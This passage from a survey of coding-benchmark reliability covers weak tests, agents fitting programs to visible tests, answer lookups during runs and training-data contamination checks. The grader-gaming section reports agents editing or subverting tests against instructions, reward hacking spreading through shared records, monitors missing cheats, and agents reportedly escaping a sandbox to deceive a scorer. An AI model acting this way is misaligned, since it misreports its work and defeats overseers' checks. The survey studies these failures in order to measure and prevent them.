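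They also looked at how many attempts to allow if a wrong program does harm, as a hidden bug in real software would. A right program earned one point, a wrong one that passed the check lost up to eight, and finding no passing program scored zero. The best limit was often below ten attempts, and it was sometimes zero when the penalty was larger than the reward. Most benchmarks have no such penalty. They score a wrong answer the same as no answer, at zero, so raising the limit can't lower the expected score, even where a careful user would want the agent to give up.

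*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that tests can also reject a correct program. This does less damage in a resampling loop, because the agent usually only needs to draw another sample.

Agents often have to write their own tests, and those can be weak too. *SWE Atlas* includes tasks in which an agent writes tests for existing code. The benchmark runs the tests on the working code and then on a copy with the function under test replaced by a stub, so good tests should fail on the copy. In one task, the stub for a function that processes email simply returned 0. GPT-5.4 wrote a test using messages that the program had already processed, for which the working function also returns 0 and changes nothing, so the test passed on both versions. Weak tests like this were a recurring reason for failure among the top models. An agent that checked its own repairs with them would have a high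 f.

The remedy is a stricter check. A proof checker never passes an invalid proof, but few tasks come with a formal statement that an agent could prove. For ordinary code, someone has to write more tests, and tests don't cover everything. In SWE Atlas, agents asked to restructure code without changing its behaviour passed the tests on 60% to 80% of tasks. Their success rates were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower on a list of essential requirements, such as removing code that was no longer needed. Software engineers had to write these lists, with about 17 items per task. Another model graded the results, which adds some error.

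### Programs written for the visible tests

The formula treats f as fixed, which is reasonable for blind resampling, where the model never sees the tests. But an agent that reads the tests or their error messages can tailor its program to them. In the extreme case, the program returns the expected outputs for the test inputs and does nothing useful on other inputs.

The usual measure of fitting to the tests is the gap between success on visible tests and on hidden ones. But this gap also includes honest mistakes in cases the visible tests miss. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) excludes those mistakes by altering tests from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench so that they contradict the task description. In one task, the agent must write a function that counts certain numbers in a range. For one test input the right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The agents were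 told to prioritise the description, so a program that passed had either been fitted to the test or interfered with it. Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate on these tasks the cheating rate.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one value had been altered, but only 2.9% of such tasks from LiveCodeBench. The two sets differ in difficulty, and the agents also had a full set of tools for SWE-bench but a minimal harness for LiveCodeBench.

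The agents could submit up to ten times, with feedback on the failed tests. On average across the models, allowing more than one submission raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks with visible tests from 80% to 83%. It also raised the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Some of the 3-point gain on ordinary tasks may therefore come from programs fitted to the tests, though we can't tell how much. Agents can often pass ordinary tasks without cheating, so they have less need to cheat there.

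Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but it also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Part of that drop may have come from losing legitimate help, since tests can contain requirements that the description omits, such as the `edit_only` parameter in django-14725. Scores on the ordinary tasks recovered when agents could read the tests but not change them, though agents could still fit their programs to the tests.

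### Choosing with the scoring tests

Hidden tests offer less protection if their results determine when the agent stops or which draft it submits. Even a "pass" or "fail" then gives the system information that a real user rarely has, because someone who asks for a new feature doesn't usually have a complete set of tests for it.

The 33-point gap between choosing Codex samples with and without the tests suggests that this help from the tests can raise a score substantially. In Verma's experiment, a user who picked a draft at random, without the tests, would succeed about as often as with a single attempt.

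Current agents are still inconsistent enough that choosing among several attempts can raise their scores. *SWE Atlas* ran each agent three times per task. GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's Codex harness, succeeded in 43.5% of runs on average, but in all three runs on only 29.2% of tasks. From these figures, we can calculate that at least one run succeeded on between 51% and 72% of tasks. Choosing perfectly among the three runs would therefore add between 7 and 29 points, without any change to the model or its programs.

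If the same weak tests are used both to choose an answer and to score it, a wrong answer that passes is counted as solved. In the table above, an agent with a 1% chance of solving a task per attempt would get a reported score of 95% after 50 attempts, but would have solved only 16% of the tasks. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the gap they found entirely if they had used the original tests for both purposes.

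An evaluation can control for this by letting the agent choose its answer with one set of tests and scoring that single submission with another. This usually lowers the score, because the agent has less information when choosing. Voting is one way to choose without tests, but it works only when right answers are common. *Large Language Monkeys* drew 10,000 samples for each of a set of mathematics problems. For many of these problems, right answers appeared but were rare, so the most common answer could still be wrong.

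Even when each submission is tested separately, developers can still make the same kind of choice between versions of a harness, for instance by tuning the harness on a benchmark's public tasks.

### Answers found during the run

An agent that can use the internet may find the published solution while it works. It can also find the solution in the repository. If its copy of Django includes the project's later history, a routine command will display the change from `$` to `\Z`. A training cutoff doesn't prevent this, because the answer enters the prompt during the run.

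Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web before answering medical questions. They distinguished between search results that link to likely benchmark material, pages that contain the question or its source but no answer, and pages that contain both question and answer. Only the pages with answers helped consistently. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, the agent Tongyi Deep Research had the right answer in 8% of cases just before it found such a page and in 90% just after. The first figure is low partly because the researchers counted a step without an answer as wrong.

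The agent found explicit answers online to about a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian entrance exams. Web search raised its score from 72% to 87%, and leaving those questions out lowers it to about 85%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from ordinary research, although questions with answers online may differ in difficulty from the rest.

Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. This appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those where the search returned no suspicious link (20.8%). But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, so copied answers can account for at most 2 points. The rest of the difference may be due to chance or to easier questions in one group.

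Finding an answer also adds little to the score if the agent would have got the question right anyway. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

The SWE Atlas team replaced each repository's history with a new one before the test. Their harness needed internet access, so they checked the agents' tool calls for attempts to look up the solution. They found possible lookups in 4 of 210 trials, all by OpenAI models. All four trials failed, so these lookups didn't raise the scores, but the team still recommends turning off internet access in future.

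Isolation makes the test less realistic, because programmers consult documentation and a project's history all the time. An evaluator can instead give all agents the same fixed collection of documents, but someone has to check that it doesn't contain the answers. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no answers to the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Private tasks avoid the problem, but outsiders can't inspect them or repeat the evaluation.

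Isolation can also fail. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from the offline environment of a cybersecurity benchmark. They attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, and exchanged tens of thousands of messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

### Gaming the grader

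Some agents tamper with the scoring instead of doing the task. In ImpossibleBench, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, despite explicit instructions not to. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, including writing programs that interfered with how the tests compared results. Zhong and colleagues suggest that repeated submissions encourage this because a model may be more inclined to cheat after its honest attempts fail.

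Clear instructions greatly reduced cheating in some models. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under loose instructions, but in only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. With the same strict instructions, o3 cheated in 33% of cases. On SWE-bench, letting agents stop and call for a human reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1 and slightly lowered scores on ordinary tasks.

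Those models date from 2025, and newer ones vary widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal gives figures of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences between the lowest rates mean little because the estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

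We can't subtract these rates from a benchmark score. Gray Swan counts more than attacks on a grader. In one example, an agent told to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using. An agent that cheats may also fail the task, or may have been able to solve it honestly. The rates are more useful as a guide to which models' runs need close inspection.

The UK's AI Security Institute used a model to check agents' reasoning and actions in cybersecurity tests for cheating. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, puts the share of runs with attempted cheating at 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with three other models in between. The attempts included searching online for existing solutions. The institute treats the results as lower bounds because the monitoring model may miss some cases. Its staff also checked runs by hand to make sure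 cheating had not affected the published scores, which takes expert time that many evaluators don't have.

Automatic monitors are cheaper, but they miss more cheating as tasks get more complicated. In ImpossibleBench, they caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in the tasks, and software can reliably detect when an agent uses one. Someone has to build these shortcuts into each task, and an agent that cheats in another way would presumably go undetected.

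Detecting a cheat may not be enough when several agents share a record of their attempts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, including agents of a kind that rarely did so alone. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Removing cheats from the shared record would be safer, but agents would also lose any honest work those attempts contained.

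## How can one tell that a model has seen the test tasks?

An evaluator can block lookups and tampering during a run, but whatever a model learned in training stays in its weights. The methods for checking whether that includes the test tasks depend on what the evaluator can examine. Developers can search the training data. Outsiders can measure the probability a model assigns to a given text if its weights are public or the developer's service returns token probabilities. For most leading models, outsiders can see only the answers.

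### Searching the training data

A typical overlap search breaks each task into runs of perhaps 13 consecutive words and flags the task if any of these runs appears in a training document. Exact matching misses paraphrases and translations. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) mentions software that looks for rephrased test items, but that software also needs the training data.

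Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's own search for test tasks in it. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons for caution. Filters have failed because of bugs, developers have often checked only some benchmarks, and some models have been released without a contamination study.

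Open collections of code give an idea of how many test tasks models may have seen. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) searched The Stack v2, a training set with about 7.5 million Python repositories and a cutoff of September 2023. It contained all 12 repositories behind SWE-bench Verified and the fixes for 78.9% of the 500 tasks. For five other bug-fixing benchmarks, it contained between 62% and 78% of the fixes.

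A fix can get into the training data without anyone copying the benchmark. Any recent copy of Django's code contains the corrected username pattern, with or without the bug report that led to it. Canary strings do not prevent this. They are long random texts that benchmark creators put in every file so that model developers can find and remove those files before training. OpenAI recommends strict filtering by these strings, along with password protection for published tasks, but the strings mark only the benchmark's own files, and the Django repository has none. If a model can complete a canary string from memory, its training data included some page with the string, though not necessarily the tasks.

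### Token probabilities and the order test

Training raises the probability a model gives the text it trains on, so an unusually high probability for a test item suggests exposure. It may also mean that the text is easy to predict, as a lot of code is. Some likelihood tests correct for this by comparing the probability with the one a second model gives, or with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

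Wu and colleagues tried four likelihood tests on three open models whose training data they could check. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen seen item above a randomly chosen unseen one. On the fixes in SWE-bench Verified, all four tests scored about 0.5, which is what guessing gives. One fix in astropy, an astronomy library, replaces a `1` with `right`, and the tests gave almost the same result for the code before and after the change. Some tests were much better at recognising whole repositories, and the one that uses a second model reached an AUC of 0.99 for StarCoder and 0.96 for StarCoder2.

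Oren and colleagues avoid the problem of predictable text by comparing a benchmark with itself. If the order of the items carries no information, a model that has never seen the benchmark has no reason to prefer the published order to any other. A model that trained on the published file may have learned which item follows which. The evaluator therefore computes the probability of the whole benchmark in its published order and in m random shuffles, and then calculates

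p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as likely) / (1 + m)

Suppose the evaluator makes 99 shuffles and the model assigns two of them a probability at least as high as that of the published order. Then p = (1 + 2) / (1 + 99) = 0.03. If the model had not seen the test, the published order would be equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it would rank in the top three 3% of the time. If no shuffle is at least as likely as the published order, p is 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 shuffles.

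Stronger evidence requires many more shuffles, and the model has to be run on the whole benchmark again for each one. Oren and colleagues therefore also use a test that splits the benchmark into 50 blocks of neighbouring items. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of 51 shuffles from the log-probability of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. On one dataset this gave a p-value of about 2 in 100 billion. The simple test would have needed about 50 billion shuffles to reach the same value.

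To see how often a set must appear in the training text for the test to detect it, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on ordinary text plus ten test sets of about 1,000 items or fewer, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The test reliably detected the sets that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. They found little evidence of contamination in four public models, but the test could easily miss a set that a model has seen once.

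*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, applied the order test to models with 7 billion weights and reached the opposite result, finding contamination in every model except the base version of Google's Gemma. However, one of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, asks several questions about each paragraph and lists them together. A model may assign a higher probability to that order simply because neighbouring questions are about the same subject. The test's guarantee against false alarms holds only if the published order is effectively random.

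The order test also works poorly for SWE-bench. A model that learned the fixes from the Django repository has not seen them in the order of the benchmark file, so the test could miss the contamination even if the model had memorised every fix.

### Asking the model for the answer

If a model returns only text, an evaluator can try to make it recite the task. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, the description, the published fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get details of the task from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could change the instructions and the question, and write the first words of the other model's reply.

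After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the reply contained and graded the contamination from none to strong. Since GPT-5 had the answers, it could have revealed them, so a second judge checked whether this had happened in the strong cases. OpenAI staff then reviewed the strong cases by hand.

All three models reproduced the fix or details of the description word for word for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but did not say how often this happened, and some examples are stronger evidence than others. The task django-11451 is to make Django skip a database query when a login attempt has no username. Given the identifier and part of the title, GPT-5.2 produced the condition in the published fix, `if username is None or password is None`, even though the prompt had not mentioned the password.

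The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker. For astropy-13236, the model named the right file and quoted four lines of code and the comment above them. But the published fix deletes those lines, so any agent working on the task would see them when it opened the file. GPT-5's prompt had also described the change as stopping an automatic conversion, and the four lines performed that conversion. The reply shows that Opus 4.5 remembered astropy's old source code, but not that it remembered the fix.

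If a probe fails, the model may still know the answer, because a different question might have brought it out. OpenAI also ran its probe on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix. This is good evidence that recall is harder to trigger there, but it can't show that the fixes are absent from the training data. A model that can't reproduce a fix in a conversation may also still draw on its memory of it when working in the repository, where familiar code surrounds the bug.

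Chen and colleagues used their graded probe to measure how common recall is across SWE-bench Verified. In this probe, experts reveal each issue to the model piece by piece, starting with the task's identifier and a few general statements about the problem. They compare each reply with the hidden reference material, then decide whether to reveal more of the issue or ask for more concrete details.

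Every model tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the 500 tasks. On more than 18% of the tasks, the model recalled lines of the fix or details of its tests. On the other tasks with leakage, the evidence was weaker, as the model recalled only the affected files and symbols or the logic of the repair.

The 18% figure is more convincing. Someone who knows Django well could often name the right file from a general description of a bug they had never seen, and so could a model that has read Django's source code. Running the probe on issues newer than the models' training cutoffs would show how often the experts mistake such knowledge for recall. In a separate experiment, agents scored lower when Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories.

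### Tests that reward memory

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models, for example when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. OpenAI also reports that on the task django-14725, GPT-5.2 reproduced from memory the parameter `edit_only`, which the hidden tests require. In another part of the audit, OpenAI examined whether the tasks that models still failed were themselves faulty. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

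They found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks, which is 82 of the 138:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | pylint-4551: the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions |
| The tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | sympy-18199: the original change fixed three problems, and the description covers one |
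| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, and flawed tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

A flawed test of this kind gives an advantage to a model that remembers the published fix. In pylint-4551, an agent can solve the problem completely but name its function `read_type_hint`, and fail because the tests cannot import `get_annotation`. Trying again doesn't help much, because the tests the agent wrote itself already pass. A model that remembers the fix will use the right name at the first attempt. In sympy-18199, it will also fix the two problems it wasn't asked to fix.

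Success on these tasks is therefore better evidence of recall than success on a well-described task, which a capable agent should solve anyway. The evidence is weaker when the detail is easy to guess. For example, `get_annotation` is a fairly natural name for a function that reads annotations, and an agent might choose it by following the style of the surrounding code.

The audit also makes very high scores look suspicious. According to an online summary of Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified in April 2026, so on average it failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks. Even if all its failures were among the 82 flawed tasks, it must have solved more than 50 of them. OpenAI had described such tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. The score alone doesn't show whether the model recalled many of the missing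 details, was good at guessing them, or faced tasks that were easier than OpenAI's engineers thought.

### A baseline from newer repositories

Any method that counts correct guesses needs a baseline, the number a model would make without having seen the material. Wu and colleagues get this baseline from repositories newer than the model's training cutoff. Their method, BenchChecker, needs only the model's text output and the public history of the repositories. It works in two stages.

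The first stage tests whether the model has trained on a repository. The software cuts off a piece of code just before a distinctive word and has the model continue it many times. It counts a hit if any continuation contains the exact word. To make a lucky hit unlikely, the word must be rare in other repositories and hard to guess from the code before it. The piece of code must also occur more than once in the repository, because models memorise repeated text better.

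The second stage checks, without using the model, whether the fix was still in the public repository at the model's training cutoff. If the code there is similar enough to the fix, the task counts as contaminated. If the comparison is unclear, the software puts the code from the cutoff date into the buggy version and runs the benchmark's tests. BenchChecker thus infers that a model saw a fix if the model trained on the repository and the repository contained the fix.

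With n queries and a baseline hit rate of P₀, the chance of getting k or more hits from an unseen repository is

p = Σ C(n, i) × P₀^i × (1 − P₀)^(n − i), summed over i from k to n

The best baseline was about 8% for Python and 20% for Java, where code is more repetitive. At 8%, 50 queries should give about four hits by chance, while ten hits would give p = 0.006. The actual method also gives more weight to rare and unpredictable words. The formula treats the queries as independent, which is only roughly true for code from a single repository, so Wu and colleagues remove near-duplicates first.

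BenchChecker was tested on the three open models, with 100 repositories newer than the September 2023 cutoff added for each language as examples of unseen code. On SWE-bench Verified, it found 97.9% of the contaminated tasks and wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean ones. When it mistook a newer repository for a seen one, 90.3% of the time this was because the repository reused older code, so a creation date after the cutoff does not guarantee that the contents are new.

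The method can also miss a fix that was later removed from the main repository but survives in an older copy in the training data. In The Stack v2, this applied to about 3% of the tasks in the Python benchmarks and about 10% in the Java ones. The method compares only code, so it doesn't cover bug reports or discussions.

BenchChecker reported that every closed model it analysed had been trained on the source repositories of both SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench, which is unsurprising for such popular projects. The decision about each task then depends on dates and public code, and no longer on the model's output. BenchChecker can therefore provide good evidence that a fix was in the training data, but it doesn't test whether the model can recall it.

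### Identical answers

*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) tests for recall by checking how consistent a model's answers are, on the assumption that a model will repeat a fix it remembers but vary one it works out. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine SWE-bench Verified tasks, each in five separate sessions, with only the issue text and no access to the repository. Song set the randomness of the model's answers to the minimum, but small differences in how the hardware runs a model can still change the output.

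Song combines three measurements into a contamination score:

score = 0.5 × g + 0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.2 × (1 − s)

Here g is the average similarity of the five patches to the published fix, d is how much the patches differ from one another, and s is how much their similarity to the fix varies. All three normally lie between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.6 or more counts as contamination.

For each of django-11451 and django-11099, the username bug, Opus 4.6 gave the same patch in all five sessions. It took less than six seconds on average and wrote no analysis first. The patches for django-11099 had a similarity of 0.911 to the published fix, so the score was 0.5 × 0.911 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.956. For six other tasks, the model explained its reasoning and produced varied patches, with scores from 0.37 to 0.53.

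These results are consistent with recall, but also with the tasks being easy. One of the two fixes changes a symbol in two places, the other adds two lines, and the bug reports nearly state both. A model that has never seen either fix might answer quickly and identically. The formula can't separate the two explanations, because five identical patches receive 0.5 points for consistency alone and then need a similarity of only 0.2 to the published fix to pass the threshold. This happened with astropy-7606, where the five patches were nearly identical but had a similarity of only 0.283 to the published fix. Song suggests that the model remembered a different solution, perhaps from an online discussion, but it may instead have made the same mistake five times.

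Song reports that the scores separated contaminated from uncontaminated tasks perfectly, but the final labels came from the model's behaviour in the same experiment. Under the labels assigned before the experiment, one of the three suspected tasks scored lower than two that nobody had suspected. A fairer test would include equally small fixes made after the model's cutoff. If the model gave identical answers to those too, consistency would not be a sign of recall.

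The suspected task with the low score was astropy-13236, for which OpenAI had got the previous version, Opus 4.5, to reproduce the old source code. Opus 4.6 wrote five different solutions to the task, and Song concludes that the earlier label was a false alarm for this model. But OpenAI had pressed Opus 4.5 for the exact lines, whereas Song only asked Opus 4.6 for a solution. Opus 4.6 may have memorised the same lines without reproducing them in its solutions.

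### Similar patches

Evaluators can also compare an agent's patches with the published fixes, which requires no special questions. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 204 patches that had passed the tests on a benchmark of 60 bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. Of these patches, 44 shared no line with the published fix. Another 53 were very similar to it, meaning that they were equivalent to the fix, contained it, or formed part of it.

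Yan and colleagues then read the agents' work on those 53 patches. Forty-seven of them came from just six bugs with few natural repairs. They also found that agents did no better on older bugs or in more popular repositories, although one might expect them to if they were relying on memory. With 60 bugs, the study could have missed a modest effect, but there is no sign of a large one.

*SWE Atlas* measured the similarity of two patches by dividing the number of added lines they share by the number of distinct lines in the two combined. For tasks that restructure existing code, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. Two equally long patches with a score of 0.51 share about two thirds of their lines, so the paper understates the overlap when it describes the patches as sharing a third to a half of their lines.

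Even so, the similarity on restructuring tasks need not come from recall, because restructuring often means moving code, and every correct solution will contain much of the moved code. On tasks that ask for new tests, where agents have more freedom, the average similarity was only 0.08 to 0.11. An average can also hide a few exact copies among many original patches, so the number of patches with a similarity close to 1 is more informative.

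Anthropic tries to allow for forced similarity. *Benchmark Contamination*, another page of the online summary of its system card, describes a Claude model that compares each patch with the published fix and estimates the probability of memorisation. The model looks for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounts anything a competent programmer would have written anyway. A copied comment is good evidence because the tests never require one. But the estimate depends on another model's judgement, and that model may have seen the same fixes in training.

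Anthropic also used memorisation screens for Claude Opus 4.7, and said that the model still led Opus 4.6 when the flagged tasks were left out. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that the company still published a SWE-Bench Pro score of 64.3% for the model, without saying which tasks it had flagged or what the score would have been without them.

### From exposure to points

Evidence that a model saw a fix doesn't show how many points that added to its score. The model may have forgotten the fix or been able to solve the task without it. Wu and colleagues looked at the ten best submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of October 2025 and found 30 tasks that all ten failed even though the fix had probably been in the training data. In 16 of these, the agents edited the wrong part of the code. All ten also solved 61 tasks whose fixes BenchChecker had not flagged.

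Removing the flagged tasks gives a rough estimate of how much contamination raised the score. An agent based on GPT-5 solved 359 of the 500 tasks (71.8%) and 96 of the 149 that remained after filtering (64.4%). At first sight, contamination added about 7 percentage points.

But the remaining tasks are also harder. The benchmark's authors estimated how long a programmer would need for each task, and these estimates show the difference:

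| Estimated time | Share of all 500 tasks | Share of the 149 remaining | Solved, all tasks | Solved, remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 32% | 85% | 79% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 53% | 69% | 67% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 14% | 33% | 24% |
| Over 4 hours | 1% | 1% | 33% | 0% |

If the remaining tasks had the same mix of difficulties as the full benchmark, the agent's score on them would be about 68%, and the gap would shrink from 7 points to 4. The larger drop on tasks of 1 to 4 hours, which Wu and colleagues emphasise, is a difference of two tasks for this agent. It solved 5 of the 21 remaining tasks of that length, and would have solved 7 at its original rate.

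Even the 4 points may not all come from recall. Most of the fixes are older than the models, so the filter usually keeps a task because someone later rewrote or removed the repaired code. Code that developers keep changing may be harder to repair. Measuring what recall adds would require testing the model on the same task with and without the material it might recognise.

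## How far do scores fall when familiar material is removed?

The ideal way to measure what recall adds to a score is to train two copies of a model, one with the test tasks in its data and one without. Researchers on the Hubble project trained pairs of fairly small models from scratch this way, inserting the questions and answers of several standard tests into the data of one model in each pair. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) calculated the effect from the published scores of a pair of models with 8 billion weights each. One copy of a question in the training data raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 4 copies by 8 points, 16 copies by 21 and 256 copies by 40.

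Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model with the test tasks removed from its training data, so they change the tasks instead. They can use tasks written after the training cutoff, write a new test that closely matches an old one, or disguise the old tasks.

### Tasks written after the cutoff

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, and recorded the date of each contest. A model can't have trained on a problem that nobody had published yet. On LeetCode problems, GPT-4o did considerably worse on contests held after its cutoff in autumn 2023. A DeepSeek model released shortly after August 2023 had a lower success rate on contests held after that month.

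However, later contests in the collection are also harder. Zhang and Stadie corrected for this with control models whose cutoffs fall after the last problem. The controls could have seen every problem, so they have no reason to drop at another model's cutoff unless the problems change. The estimate of what recall adds is

(B − A) − (B′ − A′)

where B and A are the tested model's success rates before and after its cutoff, and B′ and A′ are the controls' rates on the same problems. If a model falls from 50% to 35% while the controls fall from 70% to 64%, the estimate is 15 − 6 = 9 points.

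Among problems from within 160 days of each model's cutoff, scores dropped at the cutoff by 9.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither model showed a significant sudden change at the other dates tested, which supports recall as the explanation.

The same calculation showed no clear effect in newer models. The estimates were 0.5 points for GPT-5 Mini and −0.2 for Kimi K2, with uncertainty of 6 to 8 points either way. For GPT-5, the estimate was −11.9 points, which makes no sense as a measure of recall. The controls had gained more on the later problems than GPT-5 had, so the assumption that a change in the problems affects all models equally was wrong.

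Models may also do better on older tasks because they know more about the period before their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on forecasting questions about events that happened after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions. When all five answered questions from the same few months, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Models could similarly do worse on a new programming task if it depends on a library version released after their cutoff.

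A model's cutoff date can be ambiguous. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 both a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of January 2025 and a training data cutoff of July 2025. The paper treats contest problems from January to April 2025 as probably new to the model, but they predate its training data cutoff.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for new tasks that involve repairs in whole repositories. Its software filtered and tested about 450,000 pull requests in much the same way as SWE-bench, but a language model wrote the installation instructions for each project. This produced 21,336 tasks, from which the team selected 294 for a benchmark. The benchmark's leaderboard marks results that include issues older than the model's release. The benchmark keeps growing, and *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 tasks.

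Badertdinov and colleagues compared seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on new tasks from March and April 2025. They used the same harness for every model on the new tasks and averaged five runs.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 |
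| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.7 |

Every model scored lower on the new tasks, as we would expect if recall had helped on the old ones. But experts had screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand, whereas a model rated the quality of those in SWE-rebench. Its ratings of whether a task's tests were sound matched the human labels only 67% of the time. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower every model's score. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which describes a later collection, found that agents solved substantially more of the clean tasks than of those with diagnosed defects.

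Comparing the two DeepSeek versions partly avoids this problem, because both were tested on the same tasks. The March version led by 4.5 points on the old tasks but trailed by 0.6 on the new ones. It may have recalled more of SWE-bench Verified than its predecessor. But judging by the percentages, there were only about 105 new tasks, so a few of them could account for the difference.

### A newly written twin

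A new test can also copy the style and difficulty of an old one. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created GSM1k to match GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. Human writers, working without language models, saw three GSM8k problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem, and the team discarded it if the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after further checks and a selection to make the answers similar in size to those in GSM8k.

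The researchers tested whether GSM8k and GSM1k were equally hard. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Other people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five and succeeded 21.8% of the time; guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Two models whose training data predated GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

Some models were up to 8 points less accurate on GSM1k than on GSM8k, with consistent gaps in the Phi and Mistral families. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to have larger gaps, although the relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). The leading models of the time showed little or no gap.

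A model with a small gap may still have seen the old test, because a strong model can solve the problems without recalling the answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for just one model. The weaker models also relied on more than recall. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them.

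*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the gaps could have other causes. The twin may be harder in a way that nobody measured, or a model may have adapted to GSM8k's style without memorising any answers. The human solving rates make it less likely that the twin is harder, but people and models don't always find the same problems hard.

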